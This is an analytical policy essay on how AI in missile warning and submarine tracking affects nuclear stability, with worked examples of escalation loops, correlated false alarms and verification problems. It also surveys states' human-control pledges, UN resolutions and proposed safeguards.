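Forecasts of a "transparent ocean" differ mainly over how soon it will come. An article from City St George's, a university in London, suggests the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. In *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 study from the Australian National University, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues expected the oceans to become broadly transparent by the 2050s. Stefanick thinks missile submarines will probably remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. He and Bradbury's group could both be right about the next two decades.

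Sanchez (2026) is more skeptical in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

On the other side, Chen, writing in the South China Morning Post, describes a study by engineers at a Chinese helicopter institute who say that an AI-driven hunting system could leave a submarine almost no chance of surviving (the widely quoted figure is 5 percent). Two RUSI analysts replied, according to Asia Times, that such a system would need several connected layers of sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on the submarines it was hunting. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* reports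 that China plans a five-layer network for tracking submarines in real time. However, CSIS's *Building Undersea Power* reports that most scholars still place China's undersea forces far behind Western ones.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that states have stayed safe from a disarming strike because preparing one costs too much. He predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a large lead in AI could then afford dense constellations of radar and laser satellites, fleets of underwater drones and tens of thousands of missile interceptors, while its rival still paid the old prices for new silos.

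His own figures support a smaller saving. At two rocket companies he examined, research, development and administration account for about 49 to 70 percent of spending. If AI eliminated all of that spending, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove roughly 70 to 80 percent of the remaining production costs. Pimpale expects large savings there too, because production also involves engineers and expensive components, but he offers less evidence for them. He and Sanchez also disagree about whether satellites can find submerged submarines, and cheaper satellites would not help if such detection is physically impossible.

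Historical evidence partly supports each side. Winter-Levy cites research by Long and Brendan Green which found that the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s than most people realize. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, which shows that a state can be vulnerable for years before it catches up. But Winter-Levy says that even then the United States could not have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in a first strike.

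Current evidence suggests that American submarines will stay safe for a long time, and that Chinese submarines are less secure. The safety of mobile launchers is more doubtful, because radar can detect a truck far more easily than a submarine, and the defender has to rely on movement, decoys and cover.

### Why believing in tracking can be enough

A government's decisions depend on what it thinks a rival can find, and it may well be wrong. Government Executive (2018) reports the conclusion from RAND workshops that even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security".

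In the earlier launch-on-warning example, a mistaken launch did 99 times as much harm as a timely one did good, so the leader had to be more than 99 percent sure of an attack. If he believes that the attack will destroy almost every weapon he leaves on the ground, launching in time will seem more valuable to him. If it seems 11 times as valuable, he needs to be only 90 percent sure, and at 33 times, only 75 percent. The threshold falls even if the enemy cannot in fact find his launchers.

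He may also build more warheads. A government that thinks the share of its warheads that would survive an attack has halved will want twice as many to keep the same deterrent, and its rivals will then see a real build-up. Some rivals might prefer to leave him worried, and any that wanted to correct his mistake would find it hard, because proving that their satellites cannot find his launchers would mean revealing what those satellites can see.

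When a state has several rivals, the sensors it uses to watch one can also frighten another. A radar satellite that the United States launches to watch North Korean trucks will also pass over China. Rivals can also share tracking data with each other. Defense One reports that Chinese and Russian forces shared air and sea tracks in real time during a submarine-hunting exercise in August 2025.

Officials and analysts in several countries already express these fears. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University who say China and Russia increasingly worry about American technology for tracking mobile launchers. A British parliamentary committee has warned that AI could threaten second-strike forces. Even in the United States, whose submarines are the hardest to find, a 2024 Lawrence Livermore study argued for putting some missiles on trucks in case better sensors expose the submarines.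 The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) suggests that conventional threats to Chinese submarines could pressure Beijing to reconsider its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

These concerns do not show that AI caused any particular build-up. Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to Chinese or Indian moves toward launch on warning. Pimpale also suggests that a lagging state might sabotage a rival's AI development, or even attack its data centers. It would have to do so before the gap became too large, so this fear too could push a government to act sooner.

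### A loop among three states

A state that fears tracking will want to move its launchers out of their bases. The other side's warning software will probably treat that movement as a sign of attack.

In this example with invented numbers, A, B and C are rival states, and each uses software that recommends a level of readiness. Each state raises its readiness by 0.6 points for every point the other two raised theirs in the last round. The escalation starts when A's software mistakes a fishing fleet for B's submarines.

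| Round | What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sends its own submarines to sea | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B disperses its mobile missiles, and C arms its bombers | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| 3 | A alerts its missile crews, while B and C react to each other | +7.2 | +3.6 | +3.6 |
| 4 | B and C react to A's alert and to each other, and A reacts to both | +4.3 | +6.5 | +6.5 |
| 5 | All three raise their readiness again | +7.8 | +6.5 | +6.5 |
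| Total | | 29.3 | 22.6 | 22.6 |

The combined increase grows by 20 percent each round. With only A and B, the same rule would produce increases of 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, and the crisis would fade. In general, if each of n states raises its readiness by k points for every point it sees, each round's increase is k(n − 1) times the last. The loop dies out only if:

k < 1/(n − 1)

The limit for safe reactions is 1 for two states, 0.5 for three and 0.125 for nine, so reactions that are safe between two rivals can be unsafe among three.

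After the first round, every sensor in the example is working correctly. B really has dispersed its missiles, and C has armed its bombers. Better sensors would not stop the loop and might speed it up. A's officers could also mistake the activity in B and C for two independent confirmations of their original alarm, although A caused both.

The example exaggerates in some ways. Few states react equally to all the others, so the limit for nine states applies only if all of them are rivals. Officers can also question an alarm or telephone the other side. If that lowered k from 0.6 to 0.4, each round's increase would be 20 percent smaller than the last. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable similarly argued that slow human communication can help calm a crisis.

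There is no public evidence that automated warning systems have set off such a loop between nuclear states, or that any of these states lets software set its alert level. The nearest experiments are the crisis games between language models described earlier, but those games included no sensor data, so they did not test the effect of misreading it.

### The stock-market comparison

People who worry about such loops often point to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of American shares fell sharply, until it was almost 1,000 points down, then regained most of the sudden loss within about 20 minutes. Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, later described the feedback behind it. A fund company's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price.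 Other traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

The crash is good evidence that programs can follow their instructions and still produce a result nobody wanted. But trading programs react to each other directly, in fractions of a second. Military alerts usually involve people and heavy equipment, so people have more time to notice a mistake.

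In other respects the market was safer than a nuclear crisis. Everyone could see the same prices, while states hide much of what they are doing. The exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and then buyers returned and prices began to recover. No authority can pause a crisis among nuclear powers, and nobody profits from calming one the way buyers profit from cheap shares. Exchanges also canceled many of the worst trades afterward, but a state cannot cancel a missile launch, though it can stand down its bombers.

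### Whether weaker systems add most of the risk

States with poor sensors or little testing may produce most of the false alarms but not most of the risk of an accidental launch. Suppose a false alarm reaches the leader once every 100 years in A and in B, and once every 20 years in C. C then accounts for 0.05 of the 0.07 false alarms expected each year, or 71 percent. But suppose A and B keep missiles ready to fire and would launch after one such alarm in 100, while C stores its warheads separately and would launch after one in 1,000. C then accounts for only 20 percent of that risk.

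Almost all warheads on high alert are American or Russian, and the best-known false alarms happened in those two countries, perhaps partly because more information about them has become public. Su and colleagues use the Soviet alarm of 1983 to illustrate the danger of immature systems, which rich states can have too. China's early-warning network is also new, and India has reportedly been negotiating to buy long-range warning radars from Russia.

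Long thinks adding AI to American missile warning would create only a modest risk of false alarms compared with the present semi-automated system. This is his judgment, not a test result, and it depends partly on US records of past missile launches. A country with fewer records would have less material to train and test the AI.

States with weaker forces may also have more reason to automate. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that in May 2025 the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political reason to stress the danger, but the flight time is short. Long adds that a leader who distrusts his generals and has no clear successor might be tempted to let AI order retaliation after his death. If such a leader fears that a stronger rival can find his weapons, the rival's tracking program contributes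 to the risk.

### If several states relied on the same model

Suppose A, B and C each use software with a 10 percent chance of mistaking a certain unusual event for an attack.

| | Three independent models | The same model, which gives the same answer everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| At least one state gets a false alarm | 27% | 10% |
| All three get a false alarm | 0.1% | 10% |

The shared model makes a false alarm somewhere less likely, but makes simultaneous false alarms 100 times as likely. Simultaneous alarms could be much worse, because each government would see the others going on alert just as its own software warned of an attack. A saboteur who altered the shared model could also deceive all three governments at once.

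Nuclear rivals seem unlikely to buy their warning software from the same AI company. Even for general military work, France, China and the United States have each turned to language models from domestic companies. Rivals may be more likely to share suppliers of warning equipment, since Russia already helps China with it and would also supply India if the radar talks succeed. Shared equipment could have the same fault in each country, even without any AI.

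Different companies' models might also make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text. The models in the nuclear benchmark described earlier differed widely in how often they recommended nuclear threats, but those rates don't show whether the models fail on the same cases. Researchers could check by giving several countries' models the same false alarms and counting how many they all mistake for attacks.

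## Rules and safeguards for AI in nuclear decisions

Governments have so far responded to AI in nuclear command mainly by promising that humans will stay in control. In 2021 an American national commission on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar promises, but they have not agreed on how these promises apply to software that shapes a warning or a list of options.

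### What seven states have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements.

| State | Where and when | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Defense AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| France | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
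| United States | The same joint paper, and a report in May 2026 | A human "in the loop" in all cases, both in informing the president's nuclear decisions and in carrying them out |
| Pakistan | Military AI summit in Seoul, September 2024, and a later reply to a UN resolution | Human control over nuclear use is "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse" |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
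| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 NPT conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) |

Israel and North Korea have made no such promise. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation even seems to point the other way.

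The American, French and British promise covers both the decision and the actions that inform it. China and India mention only the decision. Russia's wording covers the whole nuclear field, but giving humans a "decisive role" could still leave machines a large supporting role. India has also used weaker language since February. According to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026), India's delegate told a UN committee on October 19 that the decision "should be taken by humans".

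### The American and Chinese statement of November 2024

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise, The News International reported. On November 16 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also discussed considering the risks of military AI more carefully. The Arms Control Association lists no earlier commitment of this kind by China.

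The sentence is narrower than the text the United States signed with its allies in 2022 because it leaves out "informing and executing". China therefore accepted that a human must decide, but not that humans must take part in assessing the warning or passing on the order. The European Leadership Network calls the statement an encouraging precedent but points out that it did not define how the commitment should work in practice.

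Biden's joint statement with China is a political declaration, not a treaty, and he left office two months after it. The Trump administration restated the American policy in 2026, but in its own report, not jointly with China. In a November 2025 white paper, China said that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and control "all relevant weapons systems", but that passage does not single out nuclear weapons.

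Both sides probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither has shown any wish to let a computer decide on nuclear war. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were holding no active talks as of July 2026 on how to put human control into practice. The United States and China could hold such talks through the channel for AI incidents they announced in September 2026, but only if both governments let it cover nuclear systems.

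### What "human control" leaves open

Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" if a weapon needs a person to select and authorize its targets. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve each attack. Su and colleagues note that a government promising human control could mean either arrangement. Neither definition covers how well the person understands the situation.

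Suppose software combines satellite data into a single alarm, a language model summarizes the intelligence, and a planning program lists four strikes. The president picks one and reads out his code. A human has made the decision, so the Chinese and Indian wording would allow this. Even the 2022 Western text might allow it if an officer glanced at each output, because that text doesn't say how much "involvement" is required.

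Even with a human in control, the risk of a mistaken launch could depend heavily on what evidence the leader sees. In an earlier example, a false alarm reached the leader once every 50 years. If he can compare each alarm with evidence that the software has not processed, he might reject 99 false alarms out of 100, and there would be one mistaken launch every 5,000 years on average. If he sees only the software's summary and rejects half of the false alarms, there would be one every 100 years.

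Under India's published command structure, only a political council can authorize nuclear use, while an executive council supplies the information for its decisions. A promise that humans will make the decision would cover the political council, but AI could still write much of the information the executive council sends it.

The European Leadership Network proposes, as minimum conditions, that leaders know which assessments AI produced, can challenge those assessments' assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard them. To meet the first condition, AI-produced assessments would need a label that stays attached as reports pass between offices. Time is harder to guarantee because, in Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes in total.

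Russia opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" and "traceability" in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. The terms are vague, but keeping them out of agreements makes it harder for states to define them.

According to SIPRI (2026), the United States prefers the phrase "human judgement" to "human control" for conventional weapons. Its promise of human control over nuclear decisions might therefore not apply to an AI tool that the Pentagon approves for conventional war, even if the tool's results later reach the president.

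### UN resolutions, summits and American law

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, as the United Nations reported. Mexico led the drafting. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems until states eliminate their nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying that AI will not start a decision on nuclear use by itself, and to share how they carry out those policies, as far as national security allows. The resolution is not legally binding.

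No nuclear-armed state voted for it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the other six voted against it, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. Four of those six (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) have promised some form of human control.

The opponents' reasons are clearer for a broader resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, under Biden. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare thinks the American vote on the nuclear command resolution reflects the same outlook.

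That explanation fits Britain and France less well, because they opposed only the nuclear resolution. They may have objected to its scope, since they had promised human involvement in critical actions, while the resolution calls for human control over entire command systems, including parts that already run automatically.

Some states that took the subject seriously also had doubts about the text. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it had abstained because the resolution should balance AI's risks against its opportunities. Switzerland voted in favor but said the text did not address what is special about human control of nuclear weapons and was not concrete enough about follow-up work. Egypt, which also voted in favor, complained that the drafters had weakened the text to gain the support of nuclear-armed states but had persuaded none of them.

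The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda. That December, 75 members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have had more success with nuclear-armed states. At Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that repeats the Western wording on informing and executing nuclear decisions. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan were among them, but China and India have not endorsed it. The blueprint is not legally binding either. The five nuclear states that the NPT recognizes also sponsor an expert dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not discuss AI, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit concerned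 with AI risks.

The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy rules out a computer launching missiles by itself. It applies less clearly to AI that advises the president, because it covers how officers carry out a decision, not how the president reaches it.

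### Safeguards and what each would catch

Practical safeguards are more specific than promises of human control. Most of them work even if only one state adopts them.

| Safeguard | What it would catch | What it could miss | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before adoption | A tool whose errors could spread to a launch decision | Failures that nobody imagined | One state |
| Independent sensors | A fault or invented threat in one system | A harmless rocket that every sensor detects | One state |
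| Testing on rare events | Wrong labels and false confidence in unfamiliar situations | Events that the testers did not think of | One state |
| A required "wait" option | A list that contains only strikes | A leader who ignores the option | One state |
| Longer decision time | Errors that later evidence would expose | Errors that no later evidence contradicts | One state, though rivals can help |
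| Crisis hotlines | Misread movements and accidental launches | Lies, and calls that nobody answers | At least two states |
| Notice of launches | Tests and research rockets that look like attacks | Accidental launches, and notices that never reach the radar crew | At least two states |

**Risk assessment** should cover a tool's possible later uses as well as its initial one. The Federation of American Scientists recommends starting with lower-risk uses, such as maintenance, and guarding against "function creep". Software that predicts which missiles will need repair could later be used to rank missiles by their readiness to fire, and then to recommend which to use in a strike. Each new use would need its own assessment.

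**Independent sensors** help only if their data stay separate until a person sees them. If one AI program combines satellite and radar data into a single score, an error in the program affects both sets of data. A warning center could run the program but also require officers to read each sensor's own report.

**Testing on rare events** takes many trials. By the rule used earlier (3 divided by the number of error-free tests), showing that a program gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 cases would take 30,000 tests without a false alarm. A computer might run that many simulations overnight, but a crew that practiced ten cases a day would need more than eight years. The military would therefore know much more about the software than about how people use it. It would also need to repeat the tests after an update, which could change the software's behavior.

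**A required "wait" option** would be more useful if it came with a description of what the leader could learn by waiting. For example, the screen might show that ground radars should confirm or contradict the satellite data within four minutes. The leader could then weigh the value of that evidence against the number of missiles he might lose in those minutes.

A state can give its own leader **more time to decide** by protecting its command system and abandoning launch on warning. Rivals could also keep missile submarines away from each other's coasts, which would lengthen the missiles' flight time. But this would be difficult to check, because a submarine that others can easily locate is no longer a safe deterrent. Since 1998, India has sponsored a yearly UN resolution whose proposals include taking nuclear weapons off high alert. Taking weapons off alert could work better for land-based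 missiles, because satellites may be able to detect some of the changes.

**Crisis hotlines** let one government ask another what it is doing. Washington and Moscow set up the first in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline call might have stopped the three-state loop that began with a fishing fleet. But hotlines help only if governments use them. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly admitted the mistake two days later.

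**Advance notice of launches** gives radar crews a reason to doubt an alarm. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile tests, and in 2005 India and Pakistan agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. Neither agreement would have helped in March 2022, because the launch was accidental and nobody could have announced it beforehand. A state might also announce a test to disguise an attack, but radar crews would probably not mistake a hundred missiles for a test.

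Governments could also report on their safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* includes a proposal that military officials report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations and submit to independent audits. A national auditor with access to secret systems could catch a skipped test or a tool that had been put to a new use. The auditor's report might reassure the country's own legislature, but a rival state would have little reason to trust it.

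### Why limits on software are hard to verify

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. A missile silo takes months or years to build, and satellites can photograph the work. Software is not visible in this way, and a state could replace it minutes after an inspector leaves.

Suppose two states, A and B, agree that their warning software will never recommend a launch. A shows B's inspectors a program that obeys the rule. The inspectors could compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and check it again on their next visit. Matching fingerprints would show that the file was the same, but not whether A had run a different program in between, whether the computer they saw was the one A would use in a war, or what the program would do in an unfamiliar crisis.

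The inspectors would learn more if A let them test the program with their own data. A would probably refuse, because the tests could also show B which attacks the program fails to detect, and B could then plan such an attack. Even an honest test might be inconclusive, since the experiments with simulated crises showed that a language model's advice can change with its instructions.

The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency would be a good model for the international AI agency that some people want. Private companies do most AI research, and AI has many civilian uses. AI models are also harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and follow, because anyone with a copy of a model can make another. The federation recommends gradual steps to build trust instead.

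States could verify limits on the equipment and procedures around the software more easily than limits on the software itself. If a state stores its warheads separately from its missiles, for example, a faulty program cannot launch a nuclear strike within minutes. Inspectors might also watch an exercise in which officers must confirm an alarm with separate sensors. That would show that the procedure exists, but not that the state would follow it in a real crisis.

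### Why agreement is harder among three or more

Each additional state is another rival that might cheat. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that any one rival is secretly breaking a limit on AI, and will obey the limit only if it is at least 85 percent sure that everyone else does. With one rival, it is 90 percent sure and obeys. With two rivals, it is only 0.9² = 81 percent sure and does not. With eight, it is 43 percent sure. The agreement would hold between two states but fail among three, even though each rival is just as trustworthy as before.

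Verification also risks exposing secrets to third countries. If the United States showed Russian inspectors how its warning software works, Russia could tell China, which it already helps with early-warning technology. The United States would have to assume that anything it revealed to one country would reach the other.

Trading concessions also becomes harder. China might accept limits on its own warning software if the United States stopped using AI to track Chinese mobile missiles. But the United States uses some of the same satellites and software to watch North Korea, so giving them up would also help North Korea, which would be outside the agreement.

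States would also have to agree on where to negotiate. The five-power dialogue leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The General Assembly includes everyone and can act by majority vote, but no nuclear-armed state voted for its resolution on nuclear command. Under a consensus rule, each state would have a veto. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) describes how this worked in the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The 128 member states agreed only to work toward an accord by 2028.

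Two states could start with measures that don't require much trust, such as launch notices or a shared procedure for reporting false alarms, and let others join later. Su and colleagues similarly recommend concrete, easily achievable near-term goals. An agreement between the United States and China could prevent some misunderstandings between them, even though it wouldn't restrict what software Russia uses.

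### Whether limits would handicap those who comply

Opponents of limits argue that a careful state would fall behind a reckless one. If the reckless state's software can assess an attack and prepare a response in seconds while the careful state's officers have to check every result, the reckless state may destroy its rival's forces before the rival can react. This fear already influences policy. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" military and describes AI adoption as a race.

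Whether speed is worth the risk depends partly on how often it would help. Let a be the yearly chance of a real attack in which faster software makes the difference between launching in time and not. Let e be the extra yearly chance that the software causes a mistaken launch. If G is the gain from launching in time and L is the loss from launching by mistake, faster software is worthwhile only if:

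a × G > e × L

In the earlier launch-on-warning example, L was 99 times G. If the faster software adds a 0.01 percent yearly chance of a mistaken launch, A benefits from using it only if a is above about 1 percent a year. Below that level, A is better off with the slower software even if B refuses to limit its own, because copying B would add the danger that A launches by mistake without removing the danger that B does.

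The objection is more convincing for a state whose weapons are exposed. If launching in time is worth 11 times as much to such a state, L is only nine times G, and faster software is worthwhile once a is above 0.09 percent. Indian missiles could reach Pakistan in a few minutes, so Pakistan has more reason to want speed than the United States, which keeps most of its deployed warheads on submarines. Better protection for Pakistan's weapons and command centers would reduce its need for speed, but would cost money and take years.

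Governments are unlikely to soon accept limits on AI that finds hidden missiles. A state that stopped tracking its rivals' launchers would lose a military advantage, and it could not tell whether the rivals had stopped too. This objection applies much less to independent sensors, tests on rare events and a required "wait" option, because these protect the state that adopts them from its own mistakes.
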